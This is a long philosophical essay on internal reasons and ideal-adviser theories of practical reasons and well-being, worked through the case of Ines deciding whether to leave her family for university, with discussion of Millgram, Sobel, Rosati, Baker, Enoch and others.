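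One reply is that Archie has no such reason. It would be good for the mourners if he stayed away, but that does not show that *he* has a reason to. Similarly, we will go hungry if a bear eats our food, but nobody infers from this that the bear has a reason to leave it alone. Robertson finds this reply coherent but rather quick. Another reply is that a better deliberator with Archie's motives would see what was wrong. Millgram answers that someone who cared as little about others as Archie does would probably not notice. Robertson objects that Millgram set the case up as a failure of deliberation, not of concern. Even if a better deliberator would notice, that does not show that Archie, as he is, could act for the reason.

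Lillehammer describes an even harder case, a man who cannot imagine how his acts affect others and could learn to do so only through something like therapy, not through any reasoning open to him. Lillehammer concludes that we should not make a person's reasons depend on reasoning she can carry out as she is, and that the advice model handles such people better because an adviser can understand reasons that they cannot. This is correct, but the model succeeds only by giving up the Practicality Thesis, at least in the form Millgram attacks.

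Millgram also describes people who have no particular defect. A man who grew up enjoying light verse reads a great poem by Yeats and thinks, "I had no idea a poem could be like that". Sinclair (2017), in *Reasons Internalism and the Function of Normative Reasons*, quotes this example and Millgram's explanation that what an experience is like depends largely on how the person evaluates it. Someone can therefore know the facts about an experience beforehand, make full use of his present motives, and still not know what it will be like. John McDowell goes further and allows that a person might come to see a reason through a conversion that involves no deliberation.

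Archie's case is convincing partly because we know about the mourners, and everyone but him can see his reason. Nobody has identified a reason of this kind for Ines. Millgram's examples show that she *could* have a reason that she lacks the sensibility to appreciate, but her failure to imagine university life is no evidence that she has one.

### Must a reason be usable in good deliberation?

Many philosophers think there must be some link between reasons and good deliberation, even if Williams described it wrongly. Paakkunainen (2017), in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, defends a careful version of this view. Slightly simplified, the claim is that a fact *p* is a reason of strength *s* for A to φ in circumstances C *only if* A could deliberate well in C, taking *p* into account and giving it the weight *s*, without relying on a false belief to do so. A "government house"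 reason would be a fact that favours an act even though no good deliberation could use it. Williams had used the phrase "government house" for a kind of utilitarianism on which ordinary people do not see what ultimately justifies their acts.

This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because Paakkunainen uses "could" broadly. The agent, A, need not already have the motives or dispositions that the deliberation requires, as long as it is possible for her, as a minimally rational agent, to acquire them. So the facts about university can be reasons for Ines even though she cannot now imagine it.

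Mark Schroeder's example of Nate directly challenges the requirement. Nate loves successful surprise parties in his honour and hates every other kind of party. His friends are waiting in his living room to surprise him. The party seems to be a reason for him to go in, but if he learns about it, it will no longer surprise him and he will have no reason to go. Nate has no defect to correct. Schroeder adds that if Nate loved poker, a game in the living room would obviously be a reason to go in, and it is hard to see why surprise parties should be different.

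The advice model gives the right answer here. A fully informed Nate would not enjoy the party, but he would want the actual Nate to walk through the door. Sobel calls a reason "fragile" if becoming ideally informed would destroy it, and "superfragile" if nobody could have it and be moved by it at the same time. He imagines a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried once but never want again. People who have tried it would recommend it to those who have not, though the thought of it never makes anyone want to try it. Sobel suspects that fragile reasons are common, since a person has to change a great deal to become ideal. He takes them to show that Williams was wrong to require that a reason be able to explain action.

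Paakkunainen replies that it is unclear what our intuitions about Nate are based on. The party might explain why it would be good for Nate to go in, or be a reason for his friends to urge him to. He may also have a different reason to go in, namely that he would be glad he did, and he can know this without knowing about the party. Robertson replies that Nate can act for the original reason without knowing what it is. Suppose a friend he trusts tells him truthfully that he has a reason to go into the living room, and he goes. Robertson thinks Nate then acts for the reason the friend had in mind, which is the party.

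Someone might object that Nate would have gone in even if the friend had been lying, so the party has too little to do with his action. Robertson answers that without the party, Nate would have no such reason to act for. That seems right, but the reply makes the Practicality Thesis much less demanding. If Nate can act for a reason when he knows only that he has one, Ines could act for a reason without being able to imagine anything about it, as long as someone reliable told her it existed.

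Paakkunainen's other examples help show what the requirement covers. When Captain Sullenberger landed a failing airliner on the Hudson River, he was not specifically thinking about his passengers, although their lives were the reason to attempt the landing. Paakkunainen answers that once Sullenberger had begun, he needed to think about which manoeuvre to make next. Good deliberation does not require thinking about every reason all the time.

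The positive argument for the requirement starts from our use of reasons to ask which rules have authority over us, as when we ask whether someone has any reason to do what morality demands. Paakkunainen argues that facts no one could ever use in good deliberation would be unsuitable for this purpose. Kate Manne has defended a related link by considering what people do when they reason with each other. But Paakkunainen's argument supports the requirement only if "could" is read generously, so it does not show that Ines's reasons must be within her reach today.

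### The three drugs

The criterion has held up fairly well so far. But even if Ines's ideal self has a definite answer, and that answer gives her a reason, it may not settle what she should do now.

Kiesewetter's *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011) discusses a case by Frank Jackson that shows why. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will almost certainly relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. Let relief be worth 70, a cure 100 and death −1000, and treat drug A as certain to help.

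| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Drug B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| Drug C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

The expected value of B is ½ × 100 + ½ × (−1000) = −450, and C's is the same, so Jill should prescribe A. If *q* is her probability that B is the cure, the expected value of B is 1100*q* − 1000, which is more than 70 only if *q* is above about 0.97.

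A fully informed adviser would never recommend A, because she would know which drug was the cure and would want Jill to prescribe it. Jill can work out that her ideal self would not want her to prescribe A, but she would still be reckless to prescribe anything else.

The advice model was meant to take account of the actual person's limitations. It did so for the angry squash player, but it does not help Jill in the same way. The player's temper affects what will happen if he crosses the court, whereas Jill's ignorance does not affect what will happen if she prescribes the cure, so an adviser who cares about the patient will want her to prescribe it. We could stipulate that the adviser may recommend only what makes sense on Jill's evidence. The adviser would then recommend A, but the main reason to consult her was her superior knowledge, and the adviser's knowledge of which drug cures would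 no longer affect the advice.

Ines's choice can have the same structure. Suppose, as before, that staying home is worth 50 and leaving for good is worth either 90 or 10, with even chances. Now add a trial term, after which she can come home, and suppose that taking it lowers the value of either outcome by 5. If university suits her, she remains there and gets 85; otherwise she returns and gets 45. The trial is worth 65 on average, while leaving for good and staying home are each worth 50. Her ideal self would never recommend the trial, because it would already know what the trial would reveal. But if one term is enough for Ines to find out whether university suits her, the trial is her best choice.

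### The facts and the evidence

The usual reply is that Jill has most reason to prescribe whichever drug is in fact the cure, but that it is rational for her, given her evidence, to prescribe A. Sobel stresses that Williams was offering an account of reasons, not of rationality, which he takes to be making good use of the information one has or could reasonably get. On this view, the ideal-self test can still be right about Jill's reasons without implying that it would be sensible for her to gamble.

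In *Rationality in Retrospect*, Schroeder (2022) draws this distinction with a choice between three envelopes. Amy knows that the first contains $1,000, and that one of the other two contains $1,500 and the other nothing. She therefore knows that taking the first is not the correct choice, because one of the others contains more. It is still the rational choice, since each of the others is worth $750 on average. If the first envelope contained only $200, she would still know that taking it was not the correct choice, but it would now be rational to take one of the others. So Amy cannot work out whether to take an option just from knowing that it is not the correct one, and Jill likewise cannot work out whether to choose A just from knowing that her ideal self would not choose it.

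Kiesewetter does not think the distinction is enough. Jill wants to know what she ought to do, and she can act on only one answer. Suppose she believes she ought to do whatever the facts favour. Rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, so she would have to intend not to prescribe A, and risk killing her patient to cure a rash. Kiesewetter concludes that the "ought" people use when making decisions depends on the evidence available to them.

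That view makes advice harder to understand. If someone who knows that C is the cure tells Jill "You ought to give C", the advice seems to be a true answer to the question she was asking, even though her evidence had favoured A until then. Kiesewetter tries to solve this problem by attending to when such judgements are true. He also mentions a way to combine the two standards, on which facts Jill does not know might be reasons for her but do not affect what she ought to do while she is ignorant of them. A defender of the ideal-self test could accept this, but would have to give up the idea that a person should always do what her ideal self would want her to do.

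Ines also may not always be able to find out what her evidence supports. Timothy Williamson has argued that any condition a person can be in, including a state of her own mind, has borderline cases in which she is in it but is not in a position to know that she is. Schroeder accepts this, so on his view an act can be rational for someone who is in no position to know that it is. A defender of the ideal-self test can reasonably point out that its main rival has the same kind of problem, though usually a much smaller one, since Ines can generally tell what her evidence is far better than she can tell what her ideal self would want.

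### Wants that she can foresee

In an intermediate case, a person has not imagined something properly but can predict how doing so would change her. Roelofs, in *Actually Imagining and Foreseeing Imagining*, describes someone who profits from an arrangement that badly harms another person. He knows that if he vividly and accurately imagined the other person's position, he would want to give up the benefits, and he may avoid imagining it for that reason. Should his wants change now?

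Roelofs distinguishes three answers to whether someone should change what he wants now because he knows that imagining something would change it. On the dismissive view, wants that he would have only after imagining give him no reason to change his present ones. On the "pre-incorporation" view, he should already want what he knows he would come to want. On the deflationary view, he should also change his wants, but because of attitudes he already has. The argument is that he could not predict the result unless he had beliefs or desires that would guide his imagination towards it, and those already support the change.

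Roelofs leans towards pre-incorporation, and the example supports it, because it would be strange if the man could escape criticism by refusing to think about his victim. The deflationary view seems to underestimate people's ability to make such predictions. A friend might tell him that everyone who has thought hard about the arrangement has ended up ashamed of it, and he could believe her without yet having any desire that would lead him to the same result.

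But pre-incorporation should apply only when a person knows what she would come to want. Jill should still want to prescribe A, even though she knows she would no longer want to if she had the missing information. She doesn't know what she would want instead. The man in Roelofs's example knows both which want he would lose and which would replace it. Ines knows less than either of them, so pre-incorporation gives her nothing to adopt. It could still apply to parts of her decision. If she knows that an hour spent honestly picturing her uncle's Sundays would make her want to arrange company for him, she should want to arrange it now, whether she leaves or stays.

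### The externalist answer

Philosophers who believe in external reasons can accept nearly everything that Millgram and Schroeder say about Archie and Nate, and offer a simpler explanation. Archie should stay away from the funeral because he will upset the mourners, and an ideal Archie would want him to stay away because that is a good reason. On this view, an ideal self's wants are at most evidence of reasons that hold independently of them. Sobel notes that Railton once said something similar, that his full-information account only "tracks" a person's good.

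Sinclair explains that this answer attracts people because we want to be able to criticise a person's motives, including those that would survive sound deliberation. He quotes Russ Shafer-Landau's example of a torturer who enjoys breaking his victims and finds, on reflection, that continuing will frustrate none of his desires. If no sound deliberation could make him want to stop, Williams must say that the torturer has no reason to stop. Many people find that unbelievable. Sinclair also sees the attraction of the opposite idea, that reasons are for reasoning with, and thinks a good theory should accommodate both.

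Lillehammer's objection that the advice model undoes internalism rests on a dilemma about what makes deliberation sound. If a person's own desires decide this, then wanting to follow a principle should be enough to make it sound. But someone might want to act only on false beliefs, and she could not follow that principle without true beliefs about which of her beliefs were false. If the standards of sound deliberation do not depend on her desires, then she has reasons to deliberate in a certain way whatever she wants, and deliberating is something she does. This last step is open to question, because the rules of addition determine what counts as adding correctly without giving anyone a reason to add.

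If externalists are right, Ines does not need an ideal self for part of her decision. Her uncle's loneliness is a reason to stay, and she already knows about it. But most externalists would agree that it also matters whether she would flourish at university, which depends partly on what living there would be like for her. She would still have to weigh her uncle's loneliness against a life she cannot picture.

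## Would her ideal selves agree on one answer?

The phrase "Ines's ideal self" suggests that she has only one, and anyone who compares the ideal-self test to a sum assumes that full information and faultless reasoning would lead her to a single answer. Sobel (1994) makes the best-known attack on this assumption in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, arguing that we cannot define a person's well-being by what she would prefer if fully informed. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this the most serious objection to subjectivism in thirty years, although Sobel later wrote a book defending subjectivism. Because his target was a theory of well-being, we need to check how much of the attack applies to reasons.

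### Sobel's four objections

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay about a proposal for guiding AI, sets out Sobel's objections in order.

Sobel's "too many voices" objection is based on how a person's outlook changes over her life. If we idealise Ines at twenty and again at sixty, we get two advisers who started from different concerns, and they may still disagree after learning all the same facts. We could pick one of them, but any choice of age looks arbitrary. We could combine their preferences, but then we need to know how much weight to give each self's. Or we could say that they would agree, but, as crazy88 points out, that is a substantial claim that needs its own defence.

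This objection is less of a problem for a theory of reasons. Ines has to decide this year, and on Williams's view her reasons this year depend on her present motivational set, so we have grounds for idealising her as she is now. A theory of how well her whole life goes has no such natural starting point. But her future selves become relevant again if later regrets give people reasons now, as they seem to for the traveller who will one day wish she had studied Hebrew.

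An adviser might try to learn what different lives are like by reading a complete report on each one, but Sobel objects that some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them. The reader of a report also has to interpret it. Someone who is tired of being needed would take "Nobody called all day" to describe a good day, while someone who has always been needed would take it to describe a bad one.

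Suppose the adviser lives each life in turn. If she remembers the earlier lives, they will affect her experience of the later ones. On her first free morning at university, Ines would be surprised to have nobody to look after. An adviser who has already had thousands of free mornings would not feel that surprise, so she would miss part of what the morning would be like for Ines. As Baker summarises the worry in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, a fully informed self could not know what it is like to be surprised, in which case she is not fully informed.

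Sobel therefore considers an amnesia model. The adviser lives each life in turn, forgetting it before she starts the next, and then regains all her memories and compares the lives. But remembering a life from a new outlook may be very different from living it. Suppose that in one life Ines stays at home and is proud that she never let anybody down. Once the adviser also remembers lives in which the relatives managed well without her, that pride looks misplaced to her. We can't tell from the amnesia model whether she has corrected a mistake or lost touch with what made that life good.

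Sobel also suggests that suddenly remembering so many lives might drive the adviser mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but a person who could take this calmly may be too unlike Ines to set a standard for her. One commenter on the essay objects that Sobel treats the ideal adviser too much like a human being. The objection would be good if we wanted only an accurate judge, but idealising subjectivists say that the adviser's wishes matter because she is an improved version of Ines, so they cannot make her as inhuman as they like.

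The last objection is that the adviser might think Ines, her actual self, would be better off dead. Having been perfectly informed and rational, she might see Ines's ordinary life as we would see our own after an accident that caused severe mental damage. Sobel accepts that death is sometimes better for a person. But this adviser would be reacting to the contrast between Ines's condition and her own, which is a poor measure of how good the life is for Ines.

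Another commenter replies that the adviser should recommend raising Ines to the adviser's own level. That may be good advice, but Ines can't follow it. A more useful reply draws on the finding that people feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, measured from their current position. If the adviser judged whole outcomes instead of changes from her own position, she would not see Ines's life as a terrible loss. I think this probably answers the objection, but it adds a rule about how the adviser must judge, beyond the requirements of information and sound reasoning.

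According to the same discussion, living a life may not always improve one's judgement of it. Someone addicted to heroin may think taking it is a wonderful idea, but most of us would not want our ideal selves to adopt this opinion just because they had experienced addiction. This weakens the case for making the adviser live every life. But we would then need a way to tell whether an experience has improved her judgement or corrupted it.

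### An adviser with no character of her own

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of a fully informed adviser may not be coherent. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, explains why choosing a life is unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. My tastes will be the same whichever flavor I eat, so I can use them to judge both. But someone choosing between a life spent attending kindly to other people and one spent stubbornly ignoring their feelings is also choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be like a chameleon, with no independent personality from which to prefer one to the other.

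Shemmer gives a short version of the objection that Sobel and Rosati share. To compare the lives, the adviser would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, which nobody can do. This version seems to ask too much, since we can compare two ice creams by remembering one while eating the other. But that reply does not defeat Rosati's argument, because memory does not give the adviser a standard of comparison. She could remember perfectly how each life seemed to the woman living it and still have no basis for deciding which woman's judgement to adopt.

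Advisers with very different characters might agree if we asked them only which life felt better from the inside, since they would be reporting on the same experiences. But the most satisfying life open to someone could be that of a cheerful murderer, and her ideal self might not want that life for her. This standard also leaves out many of Ines's reasons. It could establish that she would enjoy university more than life at home, but not whether her enjoyment outweighs her uncle's loneliness.

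Norlin doubts that Rosati proves the adviser impossible. He thinks she shows only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. He also points out that her arguments apply to theories on which the ideal self knows *everything* about the person's options. They might not apply to a theory that required only that the ideal self know what the person is capable of knowing.

### The same facts, presented differently

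Sobel and Rosati focus on what an adviser could know. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, adds that the way we present information affects what it makes us want. Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" relies on vivid information, but we can make any fact vivid in several ways. Ines might learn about her uncle's Sundays from a photograph, a diary or a table of how many visitors he had, and each could move her differently.

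A defender might answer that perfectly rational people are not affected by presentation. This is plausible when two descriptions clearly give the same information. If Ines is encouraged to hear that seven in ten students finish the course and discouraged to hear that three in ten do not, she has made a mistake. The answer is less plausible for the photograph and the table, since Williams leaves open what she should picture.

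We could instead require her to see every presentation of every fact, but she would still have to see them in some order. Ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. Most of these would probably lead her to the same answer, but the test works only if all of them do, or if we have a reason to prefer one order to the rest.

### Can an omniscient self deliberate?

Baker has a different objection, which would apply even if the adviser could compare lives without trouble. Slightly simplified, the argument is:

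1. If an agent is certain that she will do something, and her certainty has some basis other than her own decision, she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Any perfectly rational agent is able to deliberate about some possible act.
3. An omniscient agent is certain, on grounds other than her own decisions, whether she will do each possible act.

It follows that no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational.

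The first premise needs its qualifications. I can know that I will mow the lawn because I have decided to, and that knowledge is compatible with my having deliberated. But if an infallible oracle tells me that I will mow it, there seems to be no point in deliberating further. Certainty matters because someone who knows from experience that he never finishes a paper without a deadline can still sensibly deliberate about whether to finish this one, since this time might be an exception. An omniscient agent would already know whether it was.

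Baker also argues for the first premise. Let *p* be the proposition that an omniscient, perfectly rational agent will leave home, and let □*p* mean that *p* is true in every outcome she can still bring about. If *p* is true, she is certain of it, and no choice of hers can rationally remove that certainty. She also cannot rationally decide to stay while she is certain that she will leave. Because she is perfectly rational, she therefore cannot decide to stay, and staying is not in her power. Hence *p* → □*p*, which means that if she will leave, she cannot do otherwise, and so such an agent would have to think like a fatalist.

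The argument targets theories such as Smith's, which explain all practical reasons by what an ideal agent would choose or advise. Baker takes no position on theories with a narrower aim, such as Railton's account of a person's good or accounts of moral obligation. These theories may be able to say that the ideal agent should set aside what she knows about her own future acts because it would lead her away from the right answer. Smith cannot say this, because on his theory there is no right answer until the ideal agent has deliberated. Baker compares setting this knowledge aside to an archer allowing for the wind, which makes sense if the bull's-eye has a fixed place, but not if we define the bull's-eye as wherever a perfectly straight shot would land.

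Baker argues that the advice model faces the same problem, even though the adviser thinks about Ines's acts and not her own. The adviser is Ines, idealised. To judge every option Ines might ever have, the adviser must know what Ines would do if she became ideal, which is the same as knowing what she herself would do. Baker imagines that demons are about to torture everyone, and that a person can stop them only by drinking a potion that would make her ideal. If the adviser did not know whether the idealised person would fight the demons or join them, she could not say whether to drink the potion.

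Ines will never be offered this potion, so she could apparently manage with an adviser who knows everything except the adviser's own future acts. Baker answers that it is hard to limit the adviser's ignorance to those acts, because facts about her brain and the laws of nature may imply what she will do. The adviser must either lack those facts too or fail to draw an obvious conclusion from them. Baker describes two other nearly perfect advisers, one who knows everything but cannot deliberate, and one who deliberates despite knowing the outcome. The three advisers have such different failings that it is hard to say which is closest to perfect, and they may give conflicting advice.

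But Baker's clearest case of conflicting advice is the potion, and it is hard to see why the three would disagree about university. The argument is therefore a serious problem for a theory that must cover every possible choice, but a much smaller one for Ines.

### Greenie and the nearest ideal self

An argument published in 2022 challenges the test even if we idealise a person only as she is now. In its example, an environmentalist called Greenie wants the things most people want, such as health, good relationships and interesting work, and also has a very strong desire to protect the environment. With full information, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology, and each life would serve her desires about equally well.

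Idealisation sometimes reduces the number of options, as people often expect, but better information can also add options. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but would drop the idea if she knew that they were incompatible. On the other hand, someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit might love it, and Greenie might love careers that she has never considered.

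Perhaps one ideal Greenie could hold all these lives in mind and find them equally attractive. She would have no advice about which to choose. If no single self could do this, Greenie has several ideal selves, each committed to its own life, and some may be appalled by the others. One might even be a violent eco-terrorist who finds her work meaningful and loves her comrades' company. A believer in external reasons can rule her out because it is wrong to hurt people, but an idealising subjectivist can do so only if Greenie's own desires or the rules of sound reasoning exclude her. Smith would say that the rules of sound reasoning do. But the problem remains without her, since the ideal selves committed to the four respectable careers already give four different answers.

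If her ideal selves disagree, we could follow the one most like the actual person, but we would have to decide how to measure similarity. One ideal Greenie might keep more of her present desires, while another keeps fewer but includes the strongest. It is also unclear why similarity should give a self more authority. We idealised Greenie because her present desires may rest on ignorance, and the ideal self most like her might be the one that keeps the most desires based on that ignorance.

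### Putting it to a vote

If no ideal self has more authority than the others, perhaps they should vote. Suppose Ines has three options: *A*, leave for the distant university; *B*, stay at home as a carer; and *C*, live at home and study part-time nearby. Three ideal selves rank them as follows.

| Ideal self | First | Second | Third | Her outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | *A* | *B* | *C* | She loves learning and dislikes half-measures |
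| Two | *B* | *C* | *A* | She cares most about being with her family |
| Three | *C* | *A* | *B* | She wants to study, and to keep her family if she can |

Each ranking makes sense on its own. But selves One and Three prefer *A* to *B*, One and Two prefer *B* to *C*, and Two and Three prefer *C* to *A*. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

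Holding the votes in stages hides the cycle without removing it. If *A* faces *B* first, *A* wins and then loses to *C*. If *B* faces *C* first, *B* wins and then loses to *A*. Whichever option sits out the first vote wins the second, so what Ines should do depends on the order of voting. Awarding two points for a first place and one for a second does not help either, because each option gets three points.

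A fourth ideal self could change the result. If she ranked the options as One does, *A* would beat *B* by three votes to one and tie with *C*, and would lead on points by 5 to 4 to 3. But if she differs from One only in having learned about the fees before the lectures, it is unclear whether she should count as a separate voter, and *A*'s lead depends on whether she does. Letting the selves bargain as well as vote, in the kind of parliament that crazy88 discusses, would not help unless we first knew how many seats each outlook should have.

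Other examples have clear winners, and a cleverer voting rule might always produce one. But we could hardly expect Ines to work out the result, and she might not care about it if she did, because the selves who voted for the winning option might have had incompatible reasons.

### Letting the actual person choose

The argument about Greenie ends with the proposal that a person should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, namely the one she would choose to trust if she knew about all of them. The chosen self acts like a trustee, looking after her interests without simply following her instructions.

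Ines can choose among her ideal selves even though her ignorance was the reason for idealising her. Every candidate is fully informed and reasons perfectly, so she cannot choose one whose plans rest on a mistake. Letting her choose also makes the result less alien to her. People do something similar when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they would dislike the person it would make them.

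This proposal does not remove the indeterminacy, though it is attractive as an account of who should have the last word. It works only if there is a fact about which ideal self Ines would choose. She can't imagine any of them at present, so someone would have to introduce them to her, which brings back Velleman's problem. She might choose the engineer if she met her first, on a day when her relatives had been difficult, but choose differently if she met the devoted niece first. Specifying ideal conditions for the introductions would mean idealising Ines again, and there may be several equally good ways to do that.

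### Idealising less

Many of these difficulties arise because the ideal self knows so much. Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher, argues that even full rationality would not guarantee that a person's reasons were determinate, and he prefers a more moderate idealisation. He thinks a person's reasons are the ones she would reach through a "respectable amount" of good reasoning, given her human limits. A moderately idealised Ines could be Ines after a few weeks of careful thought and some conversations with students. She would not have to live every possible life or predict her own future.

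Tyndal, in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities*, points out that this view's standard of "a respectable amount" may be good enough for reasoning, where some vagueness is unavoidable, but does not specify *which* information the idealised person should have. Suppose a woman's father is in hospital and has left her a voicemail she has not played. It would be odd to say she has no reason to visit him because she spent six hours reading Wikipedia and found none. But we also cannot give her every fact she can access, since anyone with an internet connection can access far more than they could ever read.

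Tyndal suggests that the information should be both relevant and reasonably accessible, and relies partly on social standards to decide what is reasonable. In the United States, a home buyer should hire an inspector, so she has a reason not to buy a house whose mould an inspector would have found. But if a chemical spill years ago damaged the water pipe, and she could have discovered this only by buying an environmental report and questioning the neighbours, we cannot fairly say she had a reason not to buy because of the damage.

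These standards seem better suited to Tyndal's main concern, what we may demand of other people, than to Ines's question. However diligent the buyer has been, she would still want to know if the pipe is leaking. There is also no established standard for how much a carer should find out before she accepts or refuses a university place. Ines could speak to two students or twenty, or spend a weekend on campus. Moderate idealisation makes her ideal selves easier to imagine, but each amount of research gives a slightly different one, and they may not all make the same choice.

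### Accepting that some questions have no answer

Another response is to accept that the test sometimes gives no single answer. We keep the concept of baldness even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Shemmer thinks, reasonably, that a theory of well-being should give a determinate account of what is good for a person. But the theory should not be more definite than its subject, and quite plausibly neither of Ines's lives would be better than the other.

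This need not mean that the lives are exactly equal. If they were, a slightly larger grant would make university the better choice. But an ideal self who wants Ines to stay for her family's sake would be unlikely to change her mind over an extra fifty pounds. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It suggests that the options are not tied in the way two equally good boxes of cereal are, which may be why it seems flippant to choose a life, unlike a cereal, by tossing a coin.

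Even if we accept indeterminacy, the test can still settle some questions, because the ideal selves may agree about a good deal. We can treat a comparison as settled when every acceptable idealisation gives the same result, and as unsettled when they differ. In the voting example, all three comparisons between *A*, *B* and *C* are unsettled, because one self dissents on each. Suppose we add *D*, which is the same as *A* except that Ines leaves without arranging any company for her uncle, though she easily could. All three selves would rank *D* below *A*, so it is settled that she should not choose *D*, even though it is unsettled whether she should choose *A*.

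The ideal selves can also agree on Ines's reasons even when they disagree about her choice. All three may think that her uncle's loneliness is a reason to stay and her interest in engineering is a reason to go, but weigh these reasons differently. So the agreement test may confirm most of the reasons Ines already recognises. She can also use the test without imagining any particular ideal self. For instance, she can be fairly confident that none of them would want her to refuse the place because she wrongly believed that students may never take a term off.

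How much idealised deliberation settles depends on which idealisations we accept. If we count the eco-terrorist among Greenie's ideal selves, they no longer all agree that Greenie should not blow up power stations. We could exclude the terrorist for being monstrous, but then we would be relying on a value that does not come from Greenie's ideal selves. A wide range of acceptable selves will agree on very little, and anyone who narrows the range to get more agreement has to justify doing so.

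For Ines, even a fairly narrow range probably leaves the main choice open, and it does not rule out the trial term. The self who most wants her to study would prefer one term at university to none, and the self who most wants her at home would rather she left for a term than for good.

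## Why should she heed an ideal self so unlike her?

Suppose Ines's ideal selves agree after all that she should go to university, and someone tells her so. She believes the report but has no idea why they want this for her. She might go anyway, as people take a tablet because a good doctor prescribed it. But a patient trusts a doctor partly because both want the patient to recover. Ines's ideal selves have lived in ways she has not, and may want things for her that she has never wanted for herself.

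### An adviser who cares about other things

Connie Rosati doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible, and argues that such an adviser would lack authority even if she existed. As Norlin reports the argument, a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and her ideal adviser's wishes may not. Understanding all of a person's options can take emotional capacities that the person lacks. For example, a woman who feels no empathy may freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathise with the friends to know what this is like for them, and will then probably want the woman to be more tactful. Since the woman lacks that empathy, this wish may not move her. Rosati compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

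The pie is not quite a fair comparison for the advice model, because a chocolate lover choosing for someone who hates chocolate would take that into account. The tactless woman is a harder case. Her adviser knows that she lacks empathy but has come to care about her friends, and so wants her to be kinder anyway. If the adviser warned only that she will end up alone, she could compare that advice with something she already wants. Many people would say that she has a reason to be kinder whether she cares or not. But Rosati's argument is about her good, and it is much less plausible that tact would be good *for her* if it brought her nothing she cared about.

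Norlin considers it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted for them. A survey could tell us how many would, but even if everybody deferred, we could still ask whether they were right to.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the adviser against Rosati's objection that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are part of the motivational set, which seems right and fits Williams's broad use of the term. Ines may never have enjoyed a problem in geometry but still wish she were more curious. If her adviser has become curious, the adviser has become something Ines wanted to be, so Ines has a reason of her own to listen.

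This reply works only where Ines has relevant ideals, and she can't have an ideal about a way of living she has never conceived of. Beaulieu also argues that the changes a person undergoes in becoming fully informed are beneficial, so they do not undermine the adviser's authority. But we need to know what makes them beneficial. The adviser presumably approves of them, but she would approve of many changes that had made her who she is. Ines, given her present concerns, might not endorse all of them. And if the changes are beneficial by some standard that depends on neither woman, the adviser's attitudes do not make things good for Ines.

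### A good that leaves her cold

Peter Railton defended an ideal adviser theory, but he also gave the best-known statement of the worry about alienation. He wrote that a person's good must be linked to something she would find "compelling or attractive" if she were rational and aware of the facts. He thought a theory on which her good might not engage her at all would be "intolerably alienated".

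Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, illustrates this with Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. We shouldn't tell Ann that these things are good for her because they are good for most people. Philosophers often conclude that a thing is good for someone only if she values it. Fanciullo thinks this is too strong, since things can go well for babies and cats even though they don't seem able to value anything. Someone might also spend a lifetime enjoying food, dancing and books without valuing enjoyment, and her life would surely go better than one spent staring blankly at a wall. Fanciullo instead requires what he calls affective engagement, which is some positive feeling in connection with the thing.

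Ann is unmoved by a job she knows, but if university leaves Ines unmoved, it is because she knows so little about it. Railton's condition allows for this by asking what would attract her if she were rational and aware. It still excludes some advice. If Ines would feel nothing for university life however well she knew it, that life would not be good for her in itself, even if an adviser with different tastes loved it.

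The condition applies less directly to Ines's reasons, since loyalty to her family can give her a reason to visit a difficult aunt even if nothing about the visit attracts her.

### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that our attitudes create value should prefer idealised attitudes to our actual ones. This challenge applies even to an adviser who is not especially strange.

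Sobel, who replied to the paper, quotes its main analogy. I can tell the time by looking at my watch, and more reliably if the battery is charged and the mechanism is clean. These improvements make sense because the time does not depend on my watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, the watch would always be right and I would have no reason to charge the battery.

Philosophers who think value is independent of our attitudes can use the same rationale as the owner of the watch. They can say that information and calm help us detect what is valuable. Idealising subjectivists cannot say this, because on their view there is nothing for the ideal self to detect until she has formed her attitudes. They need another reason to think that the ideal self's attitudes count and Ines's do not.

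Defenders of idealisation might say that it gives the right verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but says it is not enough. We could in principle construct many theories that give the right verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Otherwise the idealisation is ad hoc, added because philosophers dislike the verdicts they get from actual desires.

Defenders of idealisation might also point out that people already try to imagine their options more fully before a big decision, and trust the desires that result. Enoch answers that people do this because they implicitly believe that there is something to get right, and that imagining the options well helps them find it. The practice therefore supports using idealised responses as evidence of value, but not the claim that these responses create value.

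Enoch adds that the usual motives for subjectivism favour actual desires. Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do, and the people who act are actual people, not their ideal selves. Railton wanted a person's good to suit him, which Enoch takes to mean the person as he is, not his idealised adviser. So the subjectivist faces a dilemma. Appealing to actual desires fits these motives but gives hopeless verdicts about what people have reason to do. Idealising the desires improves the verdicts but loses the connection with the actual person, which is what made subjectivism attractive.

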